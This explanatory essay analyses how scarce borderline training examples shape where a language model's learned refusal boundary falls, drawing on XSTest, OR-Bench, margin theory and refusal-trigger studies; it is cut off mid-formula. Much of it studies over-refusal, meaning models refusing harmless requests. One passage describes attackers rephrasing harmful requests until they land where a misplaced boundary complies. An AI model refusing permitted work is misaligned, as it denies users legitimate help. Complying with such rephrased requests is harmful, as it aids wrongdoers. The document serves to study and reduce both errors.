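# How scarce borderline training examples shape where learned safety boundaries fall

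## Learned safety boundaries and borderline examples

Developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests mostly by example. They collect requests, label each one "answer" or "refuse", and adjust the model until its behaviour matches the labels. A controller that has to keep some quantity below a limit, such as the number of collisions, can learn similarly from records of good and bad runs. In both cases, the examples cover only some of the possible situations. The trained system has to decide about the ones in between, and its decisions switch from one side to the other along a boundary that nobody specified.

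A harmless request can be worded almost the same way as a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the questions of how to kill a Python process (stop a running computer program) and how to kill a person. Suppose a training set marks the second question for refusal and thousands of questions about cooking and holidays for answering, but does not include the first. The rules "refuse whatever mentions killing" and "refuse whatever would help someone hurt a person" both fit every label, so the data do not determine how to treat the Python question. Röttger and colleagues suspect that Meta's Llama 2 learned something like the first rule because words such as "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe examples during its safety training. They could not check this, since Meta had not published the data.

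### A ruler with a gap in it

Suppose requests are rated from 0 (plainly harmless) to 10 (plainly harmful), and the developer's intended threshold for refusal is 6. The training set consists of a hundred requests between 0 and 2, all labeled "answer", and a hundred between 8 and 10, all labeled "refuse". A model that starts refusing at 3 and one that starts at 7.5 would both get all two hundred right, so some other feature of the training determines which threshold the model learns.

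The *learned boundary* is the set of inputs at which a trained model switches from allowing to refusing, or from judging safe to judging unsafe. On the ruler, it is a single point. *Placement* is where that point lies relative to the intended threshold, so a model that switches at 4 has its boundary two units too low. A *borderline example* is a training example close to the intended threshold, on either side, and *near-threshold density* is the number of training examples within a given distance of that threshold. The training set above has none within one unit of 6. If we add a request at 5.5 marked "answer" and another at 6.5 marked "refuse", the range of boundary positions that fit every label shrinks from six units to one. If we add only the refusal at 6.5, the boundary can still sit anywhere from 2 to 6.5, which leaves much more room for refusing too much than for refusing too little.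 The balance of borderline examples across the threshold therefore matters as well as their number.

Real models shift from answering to refusing over a range of inputs rather than at a single point. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) treats refusal as a probability between 0 and 1, which changes more smoothly than the split the developer intended and can lead the model to refuse harmless requests near the line. *Sharpness* is how quickly the model's decision changes as an input crosses the learned boundary. The boundary is sharp if the chance of refusal rises from 5% to 95% between 5.9 and 6.1, but not if the same rise extends from 3 to 9.

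A learned safety boundary can be sharp but misplaced. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took the harmless or merely controversial requests that six production models had refused once and sent each request to the same model four more times. Of the roughly 300 to 1,300 requests per model that gave usable verdicts, only 9 to 144 drew a mixture of refusals and answers. These counts are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because the automatic judges disagreed most on these responses. Still, most of the refusals look stable, which suggests that the boundaries are misplaced more than they are blurred.

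The ruler is a simplification because requests differ from each other in many ways at once. The real boundary is therefore a surface, which can be correctly placed in one region and misplaced in another. When Röttger and colleagues tested GPT-4, for example, it refused outright 52% of the harmless questions about the private details of fictional characters and almost none of the other harmless questions.

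The ruler picture also simplifies what "close" means. A human reader would find the Python question easy to judge because it resembles a harmful request only in its wording, whereas a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods is close in substance. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, looked for closeness inside the models. They reduced each model's hidden state, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt, to two dimensions. Harmless and harmful prompts formed separate clusters, and prompts of the kind that models wrongly refuse often lay near the border between them. The plots support the ruler picture, but they don't measure how far any prompt is from the threshold, because reducing the hidden state to two dimensions discards most of its information.

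### The two errors

*Over-refusal* means refusing a request that the model should answer. *Harmful compliance* means answering a request that it should refuse. If the intended threshold is 6, a sharp boundary at 4 produces over-refusal between 4 and 6 and no harmful compliance, while a sharp boundary at 7 produces harmful compliance between 6 and 7 and no over-refusal. A blurred boundary produces both errors even when its midpoint is at 6. Consistent with this, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) finds that the harmless prompts a model began to refuse after an intervention had been closer to the decision threshold than those it still answered. It also finds that ambiguity near the threshold contributed to both errors.

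Refusals of safe prompts and compliance with unsafe ones need separate measures, since a model that refuses everything never complies with anything harmful. Röttger and colleagues found two models near opposite extremes. Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), refused 38% of their safe prompts outright and another 21.6% in part, and it fully answered none of the unsafe ones. An early Mistral model without such safety instructions refused under 1% of the safe prompts outright but fully answered most of the unsafe ones.

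Many models fall along the line between these two. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often a model refused harmful prompts and how often it refused harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 for a newer set of models and prompts. This suggests that models have differed mostly in how strict their boundary is, and much less in how well it follows the intended line. The pattern need not hold for every model. In the test by Röttger and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts outright and only 6.4% of the safe ones.

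### How training sets the boundary

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on requests paired with written answers, and makes those answers more probable. Safety fine-tuning uses *refusal data*, which pairs harmful requests with refusals. Many developers add *over-refusal data*, which pairs harmless requests that look harmful with helpful answers. Without it, the model sees no examples of harmless requests during safety fine-tuning and can quickly start refusing them. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports that five models trained only on refusals were all refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 to 30 training steps.

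Preference training usually comes afterwards. It uses two answers to the same request, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model being trained writes three candidate answers to each harmful request. For each harmless request, it writes two, plus a refusal that a special instruction forces it to give. A refusal can be the worse answer in a pair when the request is harmless, so preference data can move the boundary in either direction.

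OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method, used for GPT-5, that judges the model's answers instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. It penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including those that help only partly. OpenAI developed it because ordinary refusal training struggles with borderline and dual-use requests. Somebody still has to decide which answers count as unsafe, and the hard cases will again be the ones near the line.

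A *guard model* is a separate classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe; *AprielGuard* (2025) describes one. A guard typically scores each input and compares the score with a cut-off, so an operator can shift its boundary without retraining. Users may never learn whether the guard or the model refused their request. On a set of hard but harmless prompts, Jordan found that the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, while the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of these errors therefore came from the classifier, and retraining the model would not have fixed them.

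Offline safe reinforcement learning uses trajectories instead of requests. A trajectory is a record of one run of, say, a robot or a vehicle, including the situations it met, the actions it took, and the rewards and costs. From these records alone, the learner has to derive a policy, a rule for choosing actions, whose total cost over an episode stays within a *cost limit*, written κ. Here κ is the intended threshold, and the borderline examples are runs whose total cost was just under or just over it. A data set made up of very cautious runs and outright disasters lacks examples near the threshold, as the two hundred requests above do.

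### Why borderline examples are rare

Ordinary traffic contains few borderline examples. When OpenAI built the content filter described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), only 3.4% of randomly drawn production samples received any undesired label, compared with about 40% of those selected by active learning, which uses the current model to help choose what people label next. Particular subjects can be far rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, or about a hundred in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and adds that such rarity makes these conversations hard to detect and measure. These figures count sensitive or harmful content of every degree, so the share close to a threshold must be smaller. Harmless examples near the boundary are also hard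 to find. Cui and colleagues note that random samples of natural prompts from standard data sets produce very few refusals.

Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, adds few examples on the harmless side of the line because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, red-teamers mostly look for harmful output. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that the standard collections of harmful requests contain too many blatant cue phrases, such as "commit identity theft", that real wrongdoers seldom use. Examples like these sit near 10 on the ruler, where almost any rule classifies them correctly.

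*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), from Pinterest, identifies rare violations and expensive human labelling as the two reasons it is slow to measure how much violating content users see. Borderline items also need better labellers. Cui and colleagues gave 100 rewritten prompts to three paid workers and one of the paper's authors. The workers judged 71% to 78% of them correctly and the author 94%, but the three workers agreed with one another only 43% of the time. The author's score is somewhat inflated because the "correct" label was a majority vote that included the author's own. Even so, 43% agreement is too low for the workers' labels to define a precise boundary reliably. Automatic filtering may also discard some of the hardest borderline examples that are collected or generated.

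### XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest, released in 2023, is one of two public tests that supply many of the scores in this field. Röttger and colleagues wrote its 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a safe prompt can resemble an unsafe one, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence inside a video game, definitions of alarming terms and historical events. Each is a single English question meant to be clearly safe to a human reader. The test also includes 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, to catch models that answer everything. Röttger and colleagues warn that a bad score shows a specific weakness but a good score proves little.

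OR-Bench followed in 2024 and generated its prompts automatically instead of by hand. Cui and colleagues had a lightly restricted language model write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrite each one as five harmless prompts that still looked suspicious. For example, a question about breaking into a house became a request for help from someone who had lost their keys. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was really harmless, and those that passed make up the full set of 80,000. The benchmark also includes about 600 harmful prompts and a hard subset of 1,319 harmless prompts that at least three large models had refused. Because of that selection, the hard subset exaggerates how often a model over-refuses in normal use. In the full set, by contrast, Pan and colleagues found that a significant portion of the prompts cluster with plainly harmless ones, so it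 holds far fewer than 80,000 borderline cases.

Both tests are still in use. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists XSTest among the safety tests run during model development, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) averages over-refusal across parts of both tests, and *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) scores the safe and unsafe halves of XSTest separately. XSTest has become easy for the strongest models. The six production models that Jordan tested in August 2026 refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of its safe prompts, compared with 6% to 33% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. But XSTest can still reveal damage done in training. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to refuse political manipulation, its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2% to 74% in one configuration.

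The two tests are not interchangeable either. *SSP-Bench* ranked models on freshly generated borderline questions, and its ranking agreed fairly well with OR-Bench's (a correlation of 0.78) but hardly at all with XSTest's. Both tests score each prompt on its own. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) objects that this can show how often a model refuses harmless requests, but not whether a small rewording that keeps the meaning would flip the decision. The scores therefore mainly show where the boundary falls and give little information about how sharp it is.

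## Predicting where the boundary falls when nearby examples are few

A model that represents each request by a single number, its harm score x, can predict the direction and rough size of many boundary errors. We rescale x to run from 0 to 1, with the intended threshold at 0.5, and assume that every label is correct and that the training examples fall at random along the scale. The near-threshold density, λ, is counted here in examples per unit of harm score. At λ = 100, about two examples lie within 0.01 of the threshold.

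### The gap around the threshold

The nearest harmful example above the threshold of 0.5 is 1/λ away on average, and so is the nearest harmless example below it. The empty gap around the threshold therefore averages 2/λ, and any boundary inside this gap fits all the labels.

Suppose training puts the boundary midway between the nearest harmless and harmful examples, which is a reasonable first guess for reasons given below. If the harmless example is a distance A below the threshold of 0.5 and the harmful one is a distance B above it, the boundary is at 0.5 + (B − A)/2. A and B follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, and two independent draws from it differ by 1/λ on average. The boundary therefore misses the threshold by 1/(2λ) on average, which is 0.00005 at λ = 10,000 and 0.005 at λ = 100.

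Examples at 0.1 or 0.9 do not enter the formula, so a developer could add a million of them without moving the boundary. As long as examples are equally dense on both sides, one training run might produce a model that refuses slightly too much and the next a model that refuses slightly too little.

### Scarcity on one side

If there are instead 10 harmless and 1,000 harmful examples per unit near the threshold, the nearest harmless example is typically 0.1 away and the nearest harmful one 0.001 away. On average, the midpoint moves by (1/1000 − 1/10)/2, or about −0.05, into harmless territory. The boundary falls on the harmless side in 99% of training sets, so the model over-refuses even though every label is correct and it classifies every training example correctly.

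The same arithmetic gives the effect of adding or removing examples:

| Harmless examples per unit | Harmful examples per unit | Average boundary | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.4505 | 0.0495 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.4955 | 0.0046 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |

Using ten times as much refusal data near the line makes over-refusal very slightly worse. Adding ninety harmless examples per unit removes about nine tenths of the over-refusal. Discarding harmful examples until the two sides match (the last row) centres the boundary on average, but any single training run misses by as much as before, now in either direction.

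Where the boundary falls depends on the density of examples right beside the threshold, and a large class can still have few examples there. Smaller classes often do have fewer, though, because a larger sample tends to include more extreme values. Akbani, Kwek and Japkowicz (2004), in *Applying Support Vector Machines to Imbalanced Datasets*, illustrate this by drawing random numbers between 1 and 100. The largest of 4 draws averages about 80, and the largest of 99 averages about 99. They conclude that the learned boundary ends up too close to the scarce class.

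Liu, Wei and colleagues (2021) work through a similar case in *Handling Inter-class and Intra-class Imbalance in Class-imbalanced Learning*. They drew 3 examples from one normally distributed class and 15 from another, with standard deviation 1 and means 4 apart, and placed the boundary midway between the closest examples from opposite classes. The boundary fell 0.706 from the ideal position, towards the smaller class. The expected shift for samples of these sizes is about 0.44, so this draw was rather lopsided.

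They then tried the standard remedies ten times each. Randomly discarding majority examples cut the average miss to 0.283, but the result varied a lot between runs and sometimes overshot. Duplicating minority examples changed nothing, because each copy sits exactly where the original does. SMOTE, a popular method that creates new examples by interpolating between existing ones, didn't help either, because its new examples never lie further out than the outermost real one. Duplicating examples and adding random noise to the copies reduced the miss to 0.542, because some copies landed closer to the other class. This last method is risky for a safety boundary, because noise can push a copy across the intended threshold while the copy keeps its old label.

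Splitting the gap unequally can also correct the placement without new data. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, analyse one version, margin rebalancing, which keeps the boundary τ times as far from the scarce class as from the common one. They prove that for a linear classifier on separable data, this shifts the boundary without rotating it. In the example with 10 harmless and 1,000 harmful examples per unit, τ = 100 reduces the average miss from 0.0495 to about 0.001. The boundary then sits just below the lowest harmful example, which is close to the threshold because harmful examples are dense.

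This works so well only because the example is clean. A single harmless request wrongly labelled as harmful, at 0.3 for instance, would lower the boundary. The best τ also depends on how the examples are distributed. For two overlapping bell-shaped classes, Lyu and colleagues find that it is roughly the square root of one over the minority's share, which is about 10 when the minority makes up 1% of the data. The method also requires a boundary that can be moved directly, such as a guard model's cut-off. A language model that writes its own refusals has no such cut-off.

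### Sharpness and the proportion of refusals

So far the boundary has been a single point. To describe how sharp it is, let the probability of refusal be p = σ(k(x − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The probability is one half at the boundary, b, and a larger k makes the curve steeper. The probability rises from 10% to 90% over an interval of width 4.39/k, which is 0.22 for k = 20 and 0.022 for k = 200.

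With k = 20 and b = 0.5, the model still refuses a harmless request at 0.45 about 27% of the time. With k = 200, it almost never does. But if b is 0.45 instead, the model with k = 200 refuses a harmless request at 0.48 more than 99% of the time, so asking again will rarely help. The stable refusals that Jordan found in production models look more like this case.

The proportion of refusals in the training data can also move b. Suppose that near the threshold, training requests with the same score are sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and the model has learned the true proportions. At score x, the ratio of refusals to answers is e^(k(x − b)). Multiplying all the refusal data by r multiplies this ratio by r at every score, which adds ln(r) to k(x − b). The curve keeps its shape and b moves down by ln(r)/k. For ten times as much refusal data, the shift is 0.115 when k = 20 and 0.0115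 when k = 200. Multiplying the harmless data by r moves b up by the same amount.

In both cases, ten times as much refusal data moves the boundary by about half the width of its own 10%-to-90% zone. Changing the proportions therefore moves a blurred boundary much farther than a sharp one. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) reports a compatible result for linear models. The weights on the examples help determine the intercept, the constant term that fixes where the boundary lies, when no boundary can separate the classes. If the classes can be separated, the weights affect how fast training converges.

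### The pull towards large margins

Data are *separable* if some boundary the model can represent classifies every training example correctly. Large neural networks can often separate their training data, even when some labels are wrong. The logistic curve then has no best value of k, because once every example is on the correct side, a steeper curve always fits slightly better. As a result, k keeps growing as long as training continues.

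This growth explains why the midpoint of the gap is a sensible guess. With the usual logistic loss, each example pushes the boundary at each training step in proportion to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. Suppose one harmless example lies 0.05 from the boundary and a thousand harmful ones lie 0.25 away on the other side. At k = 20, the harmless example pushes with a strength of 0.27 and each harmful one with 0.0067. Together the harmful examples push 25 times as hard as the harmless one, so the boundary moves towards the harmless side. At k = 200, the harmless example pushes more than a hundred trillion times as hard as all the harmful ones combined. From then on, only the nearest examples on each side matter, and their pushes balance close to the middle of the gap.

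*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that, for linear classifiers, gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the closest examples. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, computes the same boundary directly. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights equal ŵ·log t plus a remainder, where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and the remainder stays bounded for almost every data set. The loss shrinks like 1/t, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t. A developer who stops training when the loss looks negligible may therefore stop long before the boundary has settled.

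Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the size of the last layer's weights doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the held-out loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because the classifier made fewer mistakes but was much more confident in those that remained. In the terms used here, sharpness had grown a great deal and placement had improved a little. The error rate on each side of the threshold is therefore a better measure of placement than the loss, which also depends on sharpness.

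It is uncertain how far the theorem applies to language models. *Position* (2026) notes that Lyu and Li extended it in 2020 to a class of deep networks and saw margins keep growing on image data after the training error reached zero. But Soudry and colleagues show that Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight, does not reach the maximum-margin boundary even on a simple data set. Developers commonly train language models with variants of Adam. The midpoint is therefore a default prediction, to be checked against the model's behaviour.

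### Why reweighting can fade

Instead of collecting more harmless examples, a developer might weight the existing ones more heavily in training. On separable data with one nearest example on each side, the two pushes then balance about ln(r)/(2k) above the middle of the gap, where r is the extra weight on harmless examples. In the case with 10 harmless and 1,000 harmful examples per unit, where the boundary lies near 0.45, a weight of 256 moves it up by only 0.014 at k = 200. This shift approaches zero as k grows.

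The effect of the weights fades slowly, however. Since k grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, doubling k requires roughly squaring the number of steps. A developer who stops early may therefore see a substantial effect from weights that would have none if training continued indefinitely.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on real networks. They trained a classifier on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, about the same as when only the random starting point differed (78%). However, each weighted model's label was a majority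 vote over nine runs, which makes agreement more likely. Results were similar with the Adam optimizer, and also with 5% of the labels flipped, since the network could still fit them all.

The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, but with the most extreme weights this took more than 100 epochs, and people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Safety fine-tuning tends to be short as well, so the proportion of refusals probably still matters when most developers stop, though a weighting that worked in a short run may fail in a longer one.

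L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, restored part of the weighting's effect. The formula explains this, because the penalty stops k from growing and so stops ln(r)/(2k) from shrinking. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and does not penalise large weights, did not restore any of it. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same difference between the two methods on CIFAR-10. Byrd and Lipton point out that this is awkward for the developer, because the strength of the weighting now depends on a regularisation setting with no obvious connection to it.

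When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and reweighting the remaining examples did not undo this. The gap calculation predicts both results, because discarding examples can widen the gap on one side and so move its midpoint, while reweighting leaves the examples, and therefore the midpoint, where they were.

### When a sparse boundary does little harm

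A boundary that misses the threshold by 0.005 causes errors only on requests that fall between the two. With 10,000 training examples spread evenly over the scale, λ = 10,000 and the boundary misses by 0.00005 on average. If requests in deployment follow the same distribution, 0.005% of them fall in that gap. If the region around the threshold instead had a hundredth of that density, with the remaining examples moved elsewhere on the scale, the average miss would grow a hundredfold, to 0.005. But requests near the threshold would also be a hundredth as dense, so the error rate would still be 0.005%. The density cancels out as long as requests in deployment are distributed like the training examples.

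With noisy labels, a thinly populated boundary is an outright advantage. Statisticians express this through the *Tsybakov noise condition*, also called the margin condition. Let η(x) be the probability that a request x carries the label "refuse", so that the ideal boundary lies where η = 1/2. As Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, state it, the condition holds if there are constants C > 0 and α ≥ 0 such that, for every t > 0,

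P(0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α.

The left side is the share of requests whose correct label is nearly a toss-up. A larger α means this share shrinks faster as t approaches zero. The condition has no effect when α = 0, and α = ∞ means that no request comes close to a toss-up. "Close" here refers to how uncertain the label is, not to distance on the harm scale. If labels follow the logistic curve above and requests are evenly spread around the threshold, α is 1. If the density of requests falls to zero in proportion to their distance from the threshold, α is 2.

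Suppose a learner estimates η to within δ everywhere. It can pick the wrong side only where η is within δ of one half, and at most a fraction C·δ^α of requests fall there. Each wrong choice raises the chance of error by at most 2δ, because the two labels are almost equally likely for those requests. The learner's error rate therefore exceeds the best achievable one by at most 2C·δ^(1+α). With C = 1 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.2 for α = 0, 0.02 for α = 1 and 0.002 for α = 2.

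A larger α also reduces the number of labels a learner needs. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Active Learning with Neural Networks*, give rates for neural networks trained on randomly drawn examples. For a single score and a moderately smooth η, getting within ε of the best error rate takes on the order of 1/ε³ labels when α = 0 and 1/ε² when α = 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the excess error then requires four times as many labels instead of eight. (Choosing which examples to label can save far more: for a noise-free threshold on a line, Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, notes that a kind of binary search needs exponentially fewer.)

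All these guarantees measure error on the distribution that produced the training data, but requests in deployment often follow a different one. In the thinned-out example, if deployment requests are spread evenly over the scale, the error rate rises from 0.005% to 0.5%. This 100-fold increase equals the ratio of deployment density to training density at the threshold, which Byrd and Lipton write as q(x)/p(x). The ratio is the standard measure of how far deployment inputs depart from training inputs. If all the requests fall within 0.01 of the threshold, the same boundary misclassifies about 22% of them.

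Several groups of users do concentrate there. Nurses, novelists and security researchers ask harmless questions that sound alarming. Attackers rephrase a harmful request until it looks barely acceptable. The average error rate hardly matters to them because they can retry until they find one point in the strip where the model complies. If harmful examples are the scarce ones near the line, with 10 per unit against 1,000 harmless ones, the learned boundary sits near 0.55, and attackers can get the model to comply with harmful requests that fall between 0.5 and 0.55.

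To predict how much harm a misplaced boundary will do, a developer therefore needs to know how common cases near the boundary are, both in the training set and among the requests the system will receive. A low error rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence that the system handles requests near the boundary correctly.

### Many dimensions and learned features

The one-number model describes a boundary's position but omits its orientation. On a line, discarding examples from the larger class can only shift the boundary, but in many dimensions it can also tilt it, because the discarded examples helped determine its direction. Akbani and colleagues measured this tilt on five data sets. They trained on balanced data to get a reference boundary, removed most of one class, and then thinned the other class step by step from a ratio of 15:1 to 1:1. Equal numbers improved the boundary's distance,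 but the angle between the learned boundary and the reference grew in all five data sets, by between 7 and 31 degrees.

Having many dimensions also creates gaps between classes in the training data that do not exist in the population. Lyu and colleagues simulated 10,000 examples with 4,000 features each, 15% of them from the minority class. The two classes overlapped, so no classifier could have been perfect on new data, but the maximum-margin classifier separated the training set completely. It used chance patterns to move every example that would otherwise have fallen short of the margin to the margin's edge, where more than half of the minority examples ended up. On new examples the classes overlapped again, and more of the errors fell on the minority class. They saw the same pattern in real data, including film reviews represented by BERT features, with 2% of the reviews in the minority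 class.

An empty zone around the threshold in a model's scores on its own training examples may be a product of overfitting. Only held-out examples can show whether the zone is real, so developers should not use training scores to estimate how many examples lie near the threshold. In simulations by Lyu and colleagues, rebalancing the margin helped by evening out the error rates of the two classes. But it could not correct a boundary whose direction was wrong, and confidence estimates were still less reliable the rarer the minority class was.

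The harm score is the largest simplification. The calculations above treat x as given, but a language model has to learn what to measure from its examples. If it has learned to score requests by their violent vocabulary, the question about killing a Python process lies near 0.9, far from any gap at 0.5, and harmless examples at 0.45 on that scale will not help the model classify it correctly. A training example that pairs the question with a helpful answer may do more than move the boundary along the scale, because the model can fit the example only by memorising it or by changing what it measures. The formulas cannot predict which of these will happen; that requires measurements on the model, such as the gradients that particular examples produce.

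## Finding out why a language model refuses harmless requests

A model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process because it was trained on too few harmless examples near the safety boundary, but other faults can cause the same refusal. The model may have learned a cue from the wording of the harmful requests in its training data, or from the wording of the refusals that answer them. It may also apply what it learned from a harmful request to every request it processes similarly. These faults need different fixes, and collecting more borderline examples will not fix all of them. Most of the evidence concerns *look-alikes*, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

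### Harmless wording that becomes a cue

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video with actors posing as customers. Asking for help, making a video and endorsing a product are all harmless, but fine-tuning pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate any of these parts with refusing. Xue and colleagues call such parts *refusal triggers*.

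To extract the triggers, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, list the harmless events in each harmful training request and then rewrite the request to keep those events but remove the harm. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. They then sent each rewrite to GPT-4o as an ordinary request and repeated the extraction if it refused. GPT-4o also wrote three looser versions of each trigger. Level 1 only paraphrases the trigger, level 2 may drop one entity, event or action, and level 3 may drop any number of them.

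Xue and colleagues tested the triggers on a variant of Llama 3 that rarely refuses anything. Before safety training, it refused 3.6% of them. After training in which harmless examples carried four times the weight of harmful ones, it refused 71% of the triggers, 71% of the level 1 rewrites, 64% of level 2 and 45% of level 3. Refusals became rarer as the rewrites moved away from the harmful originals, but the model still refused level 3 rewrites far more often than before training. When the training set contained no harmless examples, the model refused at least 96% at every level. That result is weak evidence that triggers cause refusals, because a model trained only on refusals tends to refuse everything.

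They also looked for triggers inside a version of Llama 2 that they had trained only on refusals. For each ordinary user query in a set, they compared the model's hidden state at the last token with its hidden state for every trigger. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and averaged it over the layers from the fifteenth onwards. On average, the queries that the model refused were closer to their 5, 10, 15 or 20 nearest triggers than the queries it answered were to theirs. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since the refused queries may also have been closer to the harmful requests from which the triggers came.

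A stronger test is to pair the triggers with helpful answers and add them to the training data. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers:

| Llama 3 variant | Before safety training | With 22,000 Alpaca examples | With 248 trigger examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% |
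| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database queries refused (SQL-1K) | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| OR-Bench hard subset refused | 17% | 99.8% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The trigger examples worked much better than a set almost ninety times as large, at the price of somewhat more harmful compliance. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless set from level 2 or level 3 versions instead, refusals of ordinary queries rose from 21% to 55% and 60%. The loosest rewrites were thus no better than Alpaca. This is good evidence that closeness to the harmful examples matters more than the sheer number of harmless ones. (A harmful request and its trigger form a boundary pair.)

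Xue and colleagues point out that database commands such as "drop" and "inject" sound dangerous, but that doesn't explain the maths result, because school maths problems contain few such words and are nowhere near the intended threshold. The model may have learned to answer whatever resembled Alpaca and refuse everything else. If so, the problem was that the harmless training examples were too uniform, and the trigger examples helped partly by stopping that shortcut from working. The scores depend on a search for refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misjudge partly helpful answers.

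### How training on one request changes another

All requests pass through the same parameters, so a training step that makes the model refuse one of them also changes its response to others. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, express this spillover with a formula. Let x be a training request, y its target answer and x′ some other request. One small training step of size η changes the log-probabilities of the possible answers to x′ by approximately

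Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

G is the error signal, which is how much the loss on the training example changes as the model's output scores change. K, the similarity term, is the product of two tables of derivatives, one for each request, that list how the output scores depend on every parameter. K is large when the two requests rely on the same parameters in a similar way. A converts changes in output scores into changes in log-probability. Lu and colleagues apply the formula only to the first token of the answer because that token largely determines whether a refusal follows.

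Suppose a much simpler model computes a refusal score by adding up one weight for each feature of a request. The question about killing a person has the features "how do I", "kill" and "person", while the Python question has "how do I", "kill" and "process". A training step that adds 0.1 to each of the harmful question's weights raises its score by 0.3, and also raises the Python question's score by 0.2 because they share two features. If training takes four such steps for every step that subtracts 0.1 from each of the Python question's weights, the Python question's score rises by 0.8 and falls by 0.3, for a net increase of 0.5. The model becomes more likely to refuse the Python question even though every training label is correct.

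The problem is temporary in this case, because a training example changes the model less once the model classifies it confidently. But a short training run may stop before the correction is complete.

To measure K in real models, Lu and colleagues took 25 harmful requests, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary requests. They calculated the similarity of each pair by dividing the size of K for that pair by its size for a request paired with itself. Similarity between harmful requests and look-alikes started high and stayed about the same throughout safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore taught the model to refuse without teaching it to process the two kinds of request differently. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form rose to about 10% during training. The measure gives the strength of the interaction but not its direction, so a high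 value alone does not show that refusals will spread.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, do measure the direction. For a look-alike x, they define the refusal margin

m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x).

A positive margin means that the model finds the refusal more probable. Let g_ref be the gradient of the loss when the target for x is a refusal, g_help the gradient when the target is the helpful answer, and ḡ the average gradient of the harmful examples. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so a step of size η on the harmful examples changes the margin by approximately

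Δm ≈ η · (⟨g_ref, ḡ⟩ − ⟨g_help, ḡ⟩).

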